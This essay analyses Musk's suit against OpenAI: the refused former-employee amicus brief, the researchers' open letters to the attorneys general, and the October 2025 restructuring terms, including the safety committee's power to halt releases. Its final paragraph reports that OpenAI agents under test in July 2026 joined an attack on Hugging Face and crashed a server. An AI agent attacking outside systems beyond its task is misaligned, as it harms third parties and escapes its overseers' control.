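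The judge had offered to send the toss-up to a jury in the fall of 2025, but she did not. At a hearing on January 7, 2026, she said that jurors would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). By then, she had scheduled the trial to begin on March 30.

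## The former employees' brief and why the court refused it

Twelve former OpenAI employees asked for leave to file a brief on April 11, 2025, just over five weeks after Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for an injunction. Unlike Encode, which had argued from published documents, they could describe how OpenAI's leaders had talked about nonprofit control inside the company. They feared that giving up that control would encourage a reckless race to AGI. The judge refused the brief on May 1, largely because it offered facts she had no use for at that stage of the case.

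### The signatories and their two requests

The twelve were Todor Markov, Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Rosemary Campbell, William Saunders, Neil Chowdhury, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Jeffrey Wu, Richard Ngo and Carroll Wainwright. They worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, which they described as its "formative years through its more recent development", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. Goldman reported that most of them had job titles in AI policy, safety or alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

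The former employees were not a cross-section of OpenAI's staff. Candidates for safety work were probably more likely than product engineers to ask about the company's governance before joining, and recruiters had more reason to raise it with them. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI told candidates who cared about safety, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the staff thought.

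Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the former employees. Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, disclosed in *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that he had been local counsel on the brief, the lawyer admitted in the district who appears alongside one from elsewhere.

The docket shows two requests for leave, nos. 152 and 154. The judge later wrote of "requests" but of one "proposed brief", and she ruled on both requests together without explaining why there were two. The second was probably a corrected version of the first, since lawyers often refile a paper to fix a mistake in the original entry.

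The former employees offered the brief to support Musk's oppositions to the motions to dismiss, the same week OpenAI countersued him. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". That may well describe his motives, but an amicus can only comment on another party's case, and this case depended on what OpenAI had promised Musk.

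### What OpenAI's leaders told the staff

The former employees wrote that executives had repeatedly stressed that OpenAI's ability to carry out its mission depended on its structure. They called the nonprofit's oversight crucial to the company's overall strategy, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They also described a late 2020 all-hands meeting at which Altman told staff that nonprofit governance was critical, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

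Altman had said much the same in public. In May 2023, he testified to the US Senate that the nonprofit kept control of the company and that profits for investors and employees were capped. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes him saying that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". His public statements are the easiest part of the former employees' account to check, and they make the rest more believable, because if he told senators that the nonprofit was in charge, he very likely told his staff too.

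The structure also helped OpenAI hire. The former employees wrote that recruiters had used it to attract people who worried about AI safety, and that some turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. Emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit support this. Rose Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist, said the emails showed that the founders' reasoning "really was driven by recruiting needs", according to *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit*, an article by Garrison Lovely in his own newsletter, Obsolete.

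Her remark supports the former employees' claim that OpenAI used its nonprofit status to attract them. But if the founders chose the nonprofit form mainly to hire good researchers, their praise for it is weaker evidence that they thought it would protect the public. That praise could still have been true, even if they used it to recruit.

Many of these assurances were based on the Charter, in which OpenAI had pledged to use AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power, and to put safety research first. The former employees said these commitments were central to their decisions to join.

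The former employees' evidence that the Charter affected daily decisions seems much thinner. No press account of the brief mentions a product that OpenAI delayed or a project it dropped because of the Charter. The Charter could still have had an effect that nobody recorded. For example, a researcher who wants another month of testing is in a stronger position if she can quote the company's principles to a manager who wants to launch, but only as long as managers mind being seen to ignore them.

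By the spring of 2025 there were signs that they minded less. OpenAI had disbanded its AGI Readiness team and its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Obsolete also cites reports that the company had sharply cut the time it spent on safety testing and released its Deep Research system and GPT-4.1 without the safety reports it had promised. All this happened while the Charter was in force and the nonprofit was in control. Things might have been worse without them, but the former employees could not show that from their own experience.

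### From broken promises to a race

The former employees used the Charter's stop-and-assist clause to connect OpenAI's promise to its employees with public safety. They argued that after the restructuring OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to helping a careful competitor that was ahead. Encode had asked whether a for-profit company could legally keep that commitment. The former employees went further, predicting that shareholders would instead want OpenAI to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

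Their argument depends on the word "credibly". A promise is credible if the people who have to keep it will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes. Suppose a competitor is nine months ahead of OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion that spring. If OpenAI stops competing, its shares will be worth $30 billion. If it rushes, it has a one-in-three chance of catching up and keeping its full value, and otherwise it ends up with nothing. Rushing is therefore worth $100 billion to shareholders on average, more than three times as much as stopping.

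The figures are invented, but they show why falling behind can make a company more reckless. Its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while the public bears most of the harm if the rushed system is dangerous. The directors of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity would have to count that harm in full. If they own no shares, they don't gain personally from taking the risk.

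OpenAI's nonprofit directors only partly fit that description. When OpenAI set up the for-profit in 2019, it treated directors as independent if they held no equity in the company. Chan Loui told Obsolete that the law also looks at financial interests in a company's partners, such as its suppliers and customers. Lovely found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor, the chairman, had founded a start-up that was an OpenAI customer, though he had publicly promised to stay out of decisions in which he had a conflict. These ties made the contrast between a disinterested charity and self-interested shareholders less sharp than the former employees' argument required, though they don't mean that the directors would choose money over safety.

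Lessig wrote that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission". One reading is that OpenAI's charity existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and controlling the company building AGI was its main means of doing so. An unnamed former employee, speaking to Obsolete, compared it to a charity that exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and holds a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked at what price that charity should sell. Michael Dorff, the UCLA business law specialist, agreed that no amount of money would leave OpenAI's charity better able to pursue its mission.

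The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a fair price is enough, but it depends on the assumption that one project will determine how the technology arrives. The same assumption weakened Encode's claim that control was priceless.

Lessig also wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". That may well be right in the ordinary sense of "trust", since people who turned down other jobs because of a promise have reason to feel betrayed when the company drops it. But Musk used the word in his claim more narrowly, for a legal duty attached to particular gifts. The former employees had given OpenAI their work, which did not make them settlors of a charitable trust. A few might conceivably have had their own claims over what recruiters had told them, but they could not bring those claims as amici.

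### Markov's declaration and OpenAI's reply

Markov, a former researcher who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration about the agreements OpenAI had made departing employees sign. To keep equity they had already earned, employees had to promise never to disparage the company. Altman at first denied knowing about the terms, but documents he had signed later came out. Markov wrote that this had convinced him that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about his knowledge and involvement.

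Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about the exit agreements, he was probably lying about other important matters, including how seriously OpenAI took its Charter. Markov called the Charter "a smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic people "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth and its pursuit of AGI".

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, because it is hard to sign a document without knowing about it, though a busy executive may not closely read everything he signs. The second step is weaker, because a person can mislead employees about an embarrassing contract and still mean what he says about the company's purpose. Markov's firsthand knowledge of how much attention OpenAI paid to the Charter is better evidence than an inference from Altman's character.

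Markov's declaration is in tension with the brief it accompanied. If the Charter had never been a real check on OpenAI, it is unclear how much safety the public would lose if its promises became less credible. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish the Charter from the nonprofit's legal control over the company. Executives can ignore the Charter, which is a statement of principles, but a more determined board could still use its legal control, or an attorney general could press it to. Markov seems to have had this distinction in mind when he told Obsolete that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would "maintain legal control over the for profit".

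Markov worked for a competitor of OpenAI, so OpenAI could have accused him of bias. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His job and his savings gave him opposing interests in the case, so neither gives much reason to doubt him.

OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman. A spokesperson repeated that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The former employees wanted the nonprofit to keep its control, which it would have lost if it only owned shares and gave out grants. They had not claimed that it would close.

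OpenAI made a better point when it said it was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic", where some of the former employees now worked, and xAI. Someone who thinks a PBC can't be trusted with AGI should explain why he works for one. The former employees could reasonably reply that Anthropic never told its recruits that a charity would control it. A person can think a PBC is an acceptable way to build AI and still hold OpenAI to the stricter arrangement it had promised. But that reply supports their complaint about broken promises much better than their prediction of a race. If shareholders' incentives are as dangerous as the former employees argued, those incentives are a concern at Anthropic and xAI too.

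### The test in November 2023

The safety argument has been tested once in practice, in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used the control Altman had described in his Senate testimony six months earlier and dismissed him. The directors gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, which Obsolete attributes to help from Microsoft and a revolt by employees, whose chance to sell billions of dollars of equity was at stake.

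On one reading, the episode proves that nonprofit control was real. The directors removed one of the best-known executives in the industry without needing investors' permission. Investors evidently took that power seriously, because after the dismissal they reportedly began demanding that OpenAI give up its nonprofit structure. By April 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, the terms of a $40 billion funding round required OpenAI to return $20 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year.

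The investors' reaction shows that the power could cost them money, but not that it made anyone safer. They would also want to remove a board that acted erratically and for bad reasons.

The other interpretation is that the board's control failed the first time the directors used it against someone important. They had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Most of the staff threatened to leave, siding with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to represent humanity. OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to attract employees, but many had presumably joined for other reasons as it grew from a research laboratory into the maker of ChatGPT.

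This weakens the argument about a race. A board that stopped the development of a valuable but dangerous system would also cut the value of employees' equity, perhaps by far more than Altman's dismissal threatened to, and could expect at least as much resistance. It might do better if it could publish clear evidence of danger. The directors in 2023 justified a drastic decision with a vague sentence, so their failure doesn't show how a board with a good public explanation would have fared.

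A PBC's board can also fire a chief executive, but shareholders who dislike the decision can vote the directors out, as in an ordinary company. Nobody could vote out OpenAI's nonprofit board, so Altman's supporters had to threaten mass resignations instead. That was harder and more visible than a shareholder vote, and it might not have worked for a less popular chief executive. Nonprofit control therefore gave the directors more protection than a PBC's board would have had, though not enough to make their decision last.

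Altman's return didn't change the nonprofit's legal powers, but it changed who held them. By April 2025, he was one of the board's ten members. The former employees who signed the brief wanted to preserve those powers, but how much protection they offered depended on whether these directors would ever use them against the company's commercial interests.

The reason for Altman's dismissal also has some bearing on safety. Lovely cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of what they considered lies and other bad behavior by Altman, many backed up by screenshots. In one, he had allegedly said, falsely, that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing. If that is true, the complaint about candor was partly a complaint about safety, since a nonprofit board that meets a few times a year depends on honest reports from the people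 it supervises and can't stop a dangerous release if the chief executive misinforms it. That would also make Markov's declaration more relevant than its angry tone suggests.

The failure reading explains more of what happened. But the former employees only had to show that the public would be worse off without nonprofit control, not that such control was sufficient. The record supports that narrower claim, since a board that could force a public crisis was probably better than one that investors could replace quietly. The record doesn't show that nonprofit control could be relied on to stop a race.

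### The refusal

In three sentences of her first footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (May 1, 2025), Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees leave to file their brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand "the legal issues needed to resolve the instant motions".

The judge did not call the assertions false or irrelevant to the dispute as a whole. She rejected material supporting both sides. In the same footnote, she refused OpenAI's request to take notice of documents from an earlier state-court lawsuit that Musk had filed against it and then dropped, because she did not find them helpful either. She evidently wanted to consider a short list of legal questions and as little else as possible. She decided the motions on the written papers and canceled the hearing set for May 28.

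The judge decided those questions in the rest of the order. She dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, because a series of emails did not amount to one, but she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. She also let his fraud claim go forward, noting that in March she had called the existence of binding promises a "toss-up" but holding that Musk had adequately alleged them. The two rulings are consistent because in March she had to estimate whether Musk would prove his account, while in May, as The Volokh Conspiracy explained, she was only asking whether he had plausibly alleged something legally actionable. That question did not require evidence, so more of it could not have helped him.

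Her ruling on false advertising raised another difficulty for the former employees. Musk argued that OpenAI had misled him with public statements in December 2015 about benefiting humanity, and she dismissed the claim because he had helped to write them and so could not have been deceived by them. The claim depended on whether Musk himself had relied on a statement. The former employees described assurances from 2020 and 2023, long after Musk had left the board, that had persuaded other people to take jobs, and those people's reliance could not substitute for his.

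The refusal did not visibly harm Musk's case. The judge had already declined in March to dismiss his charitable trust claim, so it survived. On May 5, four days after the order, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, which was the main thing the former employees had wanted. The timing does not show that their brief influenced the decision.

### Why the judge accepted Encode's brief

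Encode and the former employees both argued that a charity should control AGI because the public would be safer. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, even though Encode had filed it without the defendants' consent, but refused the former employees' brief.

| | Encode | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Date of filing | December 27, 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Motion before the judge | Musk's request for an injunction | Defendants' motions to dismiss |
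| Could the public interest affect the ruling? | Yes | No |
| Main material | Statutes, court decisions, polls, OpenAI's publications | Experience inside OpenAI, the Charter, Altman's testimony |
| Ruling on leave | Granted | Refused |

The difference between the motions mostly explains the refusal. Public safety could count in favor of an injunction, but it was irrelevant to whether Musk had properly alleged a contract or a fraud. The judge's wording supports this explanation, because she tied the refusal to the "instant motions", meaning those then before her.

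One way to test this is to imagine the two briefs with their dates swapped. In April, Encode's polls and its account of the risk of extinction would have been useless to the judge, and she might well have refused the brief. The former employees would have had a better chance in January, when she was looking at evidence and weighing the public interest, though she might still have asked why twelve witnesses were writing a brief instead of signing declarations.

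That doubt comes from the footnote's other reason, the "factual assertions". American lawyers distinguish legislative facts, which are general facts about the world that help a judge decide what the law should be or where the public interest lies, from adjudicative facts, which concern what the people in a particular case said and did. Judges are usually relaxed about legislative facts in an amicus brief but strict about adjudicative facts, because the parties have a right to challenge evidence about their own conduct.

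Encode's brief also relied on facts, citing two opinion polls, OpenAI's tax return and a text message from Altman about canceling equity. The polls provided legislative facts about the public's attitude to AI. The tax return and the text message concerned OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI had written the first and published the second, so it could hardly dispute that they existed. The former employees' brief, however, recounted what Altman had said at a staff meeting in 2020. Nobody outside the company could check that account, and OpenAI would have wanted to question the people who said they had heard him.

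Not all of the former employees' brief was of this kind. It also drew on the Charter and Altman's Senate testimony, which were as public as anything in Encode's brief. Markov had made a formal declaration, so the usual objection that an amicus brief is unsworn did not apply to him, although OpenAI still had no chance to cross-examine him. The distinction between facts and policy is therefore a matter of degree. It best explains the refusal when combined with the first reason, because a judge who may not look beyond the complaint has least use for disputed facts.

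A third explanation is that the former employees repeated Musk's case. Courts tend to value an amicus who offers something the parties have not. Musk was already arguing that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and broken that promise. The former employees made the same complaint from a different position, but they seem to have added little to his lawyers' legal arguments.

Duplication is the weakest of the three explanations. The judge did not mention it, and Encode's brief also overlapped with Musk's case, because his lawyers had argued, partly on safety grounds, that an injunction would serve the public interest. The former employees also offered facts Musk could not have known, since he had left years before the meetings they described. No other outsider in the case had their firsthand knowledge, but that knowledge also made a brief the wrong way for them to take part.

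### How the same facts could have reached the judge

Musk's lawyers could have put the former employees' account into the complaint. For the May order, the judge had to take the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so a paragraph about the 2020 meeting would have counted for more there than in any brief. The lawyers had already expanded the complaint in November 2024, and the May order gave them another 21 days to amend it, but only for certain claims.

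Musk could also have filed declarations from former employees to support his injunction motion before the February hearing, and the judge could have weighed them with the emails. They might have helped him a little. The toss-up question was what OpenAI had promised Musk when he was donating, and assurances to staff in 2020 are indirect evidence of that. The assurances would have been better evidence of how OpenAI understood its own charitable purpose, which mattered more to an attorney general than to Musk.

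After the motions to dismiss, the usual ways to present such evidence were a declaration on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute) and testimony under oath, as at the 2026 trial. The rules of evidence would have favored admitting much of the former employees' account. The court had given little weight to xAI's newspaper articles because they were hearsay, but a witness who heard Altman speak at a staff meeting can repeat his words in court against him, since the hearsay rule does not cover an opposing party's own statements.

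Markov's views about Altman would have been harder to use. Once Altman had testified, another witness could give an opinion on whether he was truthful, but the federal rules generally bar outside evidence of particular lies when it is offered only to show that a witness is a liar. Musk's lawyers could have asked Altman about the exit agreements on cross-examination. To introduce the signed documents, the lawyers would have needed to connect them to something the jury had to decide.

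The assurances to staff might have been most useful on whether Musk sued in time. OpenAI argued that the three-year limit on his fraud claim began in 2019, when Altman told him about the first for-profit entity. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers said she could not decide this on the record before her. If Altman was still telling employees in 2020 and senators in 2023 that the nonprofit was in charge, Musk could argue that he had no reason to suspect a broken promise until later. The staff meeting would have helped him less than the Senate testimony, because he was not at the meeting.

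## Researchers' open letters to the attorneys general

*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter dated April 17, 2025, and published on April 23, asked Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. The attorneys general could act without Gonzalez Rogers, who refused a brief from twelve former employees. Five of those twelve had also signed the letter.

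Fortune counted more than thirty signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees, though ten people on the list give dates of employment there. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had supported Encode's brief; Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face; and Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both Nobel laureates in economics. Two of Encode's staff and Lawrence Lessig, the former employees' lawyer, also signed. Several others, including Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA, had expertise in company law, which Hinton and Russell lacked.

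### Building AGI as a means

The signatories started from OpenAI's amended articles of April 2020, which give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". They read building AGI as only one way to pursue that purpose, which takes priority when the two conflict. In support, Not For Private Gain quotes a 2019 interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

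The articles are a firmer basis than the website and tax return that Encode had relied on. Their wording dates from two years after Musk left the board, so it would have done little to prove what OpenAI had promised him, but an attorney general can hold a charity to its current purpose. However, the wording doesn't mention safety, so it leaves the board wide discretion over when to release a system.

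The signatories assessed the sale of control using the test from *Oberly v. Kirby* that Encode had left out, under which a charity has no power to threaten its own goals. They concluded that no price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy as much influence over AGI as it already had.

They also objected that Bret Taylor's promise of "full value" left out the value of control. OpenAI had described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's economic interest for shares in the public benefit corporation (PBC). If that interest were worth $30 billion and the nonprofit received $30 billion in shares, it would be compensated for its claim to profits but get nothing for giving up control of the company. The objection holds even if a charity may sell control at the right price.

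### The safeguards at stake

When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he listed several features of OpenAI's structure that he said kept it focused on its mission. The signatories added the Charter's stop-and-assist clause to his list and compared OpenAI's structure since 2019 with its December 2024 plan.

| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
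| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist clause | Yes | Unknown |

The "Yes" entries describe OpenAI's legal arrangements and commitments, which may not have worked well in practice. "Unknown" means only that OpenAI had not said what it would do.

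The ownership of AGI had received little attention in the lawsuit. Microsoft had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided to offer AGI cheaply, hand it to a government or not sell it at all. Under the December plan, AGI would presumably have belonged to the PBC and its investors.

### OpenAI's need to compete

OpenAI had told the court that it was harder to raise money and hire because its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. The signatories replied that this justified restructuring only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI building AGI before its competitors. They doubted that it would be, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. They argued that OpenAI differed from its competitors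 mainly in its duty to the public, and that the restructuring would remove this duty.

All these failures happened while the nonprofit was in control, which weakens this argument. The signatories partly conceded the point, writing that the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". So they also asked for a stronger board that would have its own staff and budget, get prompt answers from management, and have a majority of directors with no personal interest in the for-profit. Their case is more convincing as a proposal to repair nonprofit control than as a defense of how it had worked.

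In a footnote, the researchers wrote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and benefited from doing so. This addresses the awkward fact that some critics of OpenAI worked for Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. It also makes the safety argument more modest by treating nonprofit control as one good way to protect the public, which OpenAI has to keep mainly because it promised to.

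The signatories also responded to a possible argument that OpenAI needed capital to reach AGI before a Chinese company. They wrote that a nonprofit with that worry could give its computing power and staff to another American developer. That is consistent with the Charter, though it is hard to imagine any board doing it while it still had a chance of reaching AGI first.

OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the profit caps unfamiliar. The researchers' most practical objection was that OpenAI had not explained why removing the caps also required removing the nonprofit from control.

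### Writing to an enforcer

The signatories gave Bonta and Jennings thirteen questions to put to OpenAI. They wanted to know what had changed between Altman's testimony in May 2023 and the restructuring plan, whether directors would receive shares, and what OpenAI's internal analyses showed about the value of profits above the cap. They also asked who would have recourse if the PBC did something "clearly deleterious to humanity". An amicus can raise such questions in a brief but can't compel answers, whereas an attorney general who supervises a charity can demand the documents. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

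The former employees' knowledge was also more useful to an investigator than to the judge, who had refused their brief partly because it contained factual assertions. An attorney general's staff can treat an unsworn account as a lead and check it against the company's records, and they can also consider opinions. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, wrote in a supplemental statement that the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed" and that its duty to humanity ruled out giving up nonprofit control, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

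The attorneys general could also consider a wider range of remedies than the judge. The signatories asked them to remove any directors who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and suggested an independent body to supervise reforms. When OpenAI changed its plan, the signatories could write again, whereas an amicus would have needed a pending motion and the judge's permission.

The disadvantage is that most of this happens in private. An attorney general does not have to hold a hearing, explain why she accepted or rejected an argument, or let critics see the company's reply. On May 15, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta about a separate petition of April 9, claiming that the petitioners' positions had no factual or legal basis and echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall." In court, the petitioners would normally have received a copy of the letter and perhaps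 a chance to respond.

### OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025

On May 5, twelve days after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with "civic leaders" and the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Taylor also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

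OpenAI and Delaware therefore agree that the officials influenced the decision, but neither credited the letter. Its signatories may have been among Altman's "civic leaders". But Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, six months before they wrote. Her office says that from the start she wanted the mission to come first, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the deal to be fair to the nonprofit. She may have reached the signatories' position without their help.

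The new plan supported their point that control and the profit caps were separate questions, because OpenAI kept control and dropped the caps. OpenAI said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Strong competition does make a company less likely to earn the enormous profits that the caps were meant to redirect. But if such profits were unlikely, the caps would have cost investors little, yet investors had reportedly made their money conditional on removing them.

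### Why control alone was not enough

On May 12, four of the signatories wrote to the attorneys general again, joined by Vivian Dong of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Not For Private Gain (2025) said the change might be "a step in the right direction" but would not restore any of the six safeguards without further commitments.

Their first concern was the directors' duty. The existing for-profit company was an LLC, and an LLC's owners can set its directors' duties by contract. OpenAI's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The directors of a PBC only have to balance the mission and profit, no matter who elects them.

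The signatories also distinguished running a company from electing its board. The nonprofit managed the LLC through a company it wholly owned. As a controlling shareholder of a PBC, it would mainly be able to choose directors. It might also be able to remove them, but press reports suggested that this was undecided. The signatories argued that removal might not help much, because if the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit ahead of safety, their replacements would have the same duty to balance and "might be required to make the same choice".

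That goes too far, because PBC directors are free to put safety first. A nonprofit that chose its directors carefully could probably get the decisions it wanted. But the nonprofit would depend on their willingness to put safety first, whereas the LLC's directors had been obliged to put the mission first.

The attorneys general would also lose power, because they can require the nonprofit to do only what it has the power to do. Shareholders could sue over the PBC's public benefit, but the signatories knew of no reported case of anyone doing so since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

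They asked Bonta and Jennings to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission and the Charter into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. They also wanted OpenAI either to give the nonprofit lasting powers to enforce that duty, including the power to fire directors and executives, or to set up equally independent enforcement. Two of them, Dorff and Whitmer, argued similarly in an article that OpenAI had to commit to more than it had disclosed.

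### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead at the end of October 2025 on largely the same terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office and OpenAI signed, contains that state's terms. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection.

| Safeguard | May 2025 plan, as the signatories read it | October 2025 terms |
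|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No by default | Yes for safety and security, otherwise no |
| Enforceable duty to that purpose | No by default | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, including how they use their powers over the PBC |
| Capped profits | No | No |
| Majority-independent board | Unknown | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No |
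| Stop-and-assist clause | Unknown | The PBC adopts the Charter, but not in its certificate of incorporation |

The signatories got much of what they wanted on appointments. The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also let it remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore can't vote these protections away, though they could in an ordinary PBC.

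According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), other shareholders can also remove directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owns about 26 percent of the company. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares must vote for it. The limit on removals would matter more if the nonprofit's stake shrank.

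A greater weakness is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the PBC when the deal closed, so the nonprofit's board would usually have to discipline its own members. The terms require only one more nonprofit-only director within a year and annual training on the directors' two sets of duties. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would keep the nonprofit independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

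The nonprofit's directors may also give up the Class N shares. The attorney general has no veto over this, but the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to several changes that would weaken its position, such as a change of control or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. That is probably enough time for the state to ask a judge to stop a deal, but hardly enough to investigate one properly. Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

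#### The committee that can stop a release

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole group develops and releases models. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a system, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the PBC's board but can attend board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

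The committee's power to stop a release is easier to use than the power the nonprofit's board exercised in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive. The terms also allow the committee to act before a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds. But the committee's powers depend on a September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC, and OpenAI has published neither. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a risky training run needs the committee's approval or only the release of the finished model does.

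#### What directors may consider

The PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For these decisions, the rule replaces the balancing Encode had objected to. It is close to the primary duty the signatories had requested in May, but they wanted that duty to cover every decision.

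If two more months of testing would cost the PBC $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to release the model early to spare shareholders the loss. But they could still argue that the money would pay for computing power, and that OpenAI has to stay at the front to make AGI go well, as the Charter claims. Commercial pressure can therefore still influence the decision through arguments about the mission, and a court would find it hard to tell whether those arguments were sincere. The rule still requires directors to justify a release in terms of humanity's interest, which gives an attorney general something specific to ask about.

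The signatories regretted that the rule on safety decisions did not clearly cover lobbying, where a company's profits and the public's safety can easily conflict.

#### What they did not get

The public lost its claim to profits above the caps. In return, the nonprofit received a stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The signatories worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. The nonprofit also no longer has a right to govern AGI, beyond its powers over safety and appointments.

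OpenAI kept the Charter, but in a weaker form than the researchers wanted. A lawyer in Jennings's office called its adoption "one of the key concessions", but a promise outside the certificate of incorporation does not legally bind the PBC to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

In their November assessment, the signatories called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The October terms resemble some of their requests, particularly the rule on safety decisions and the power to remove directors. However, no source shows that either attorney general took the terms from the letters.

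### Evidence of use in 2026

Most of what is known about the committee's use of its powers comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, notes that the committee's reasons and the dates are not public. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the October 2025 terms. His account is still evidence that a committee of the nonprofit could slow a release, although it doesn't show whether the company would accept a long and expensive delay.

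A harder case came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that the company was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The October terms cover safety and security decisions like these, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

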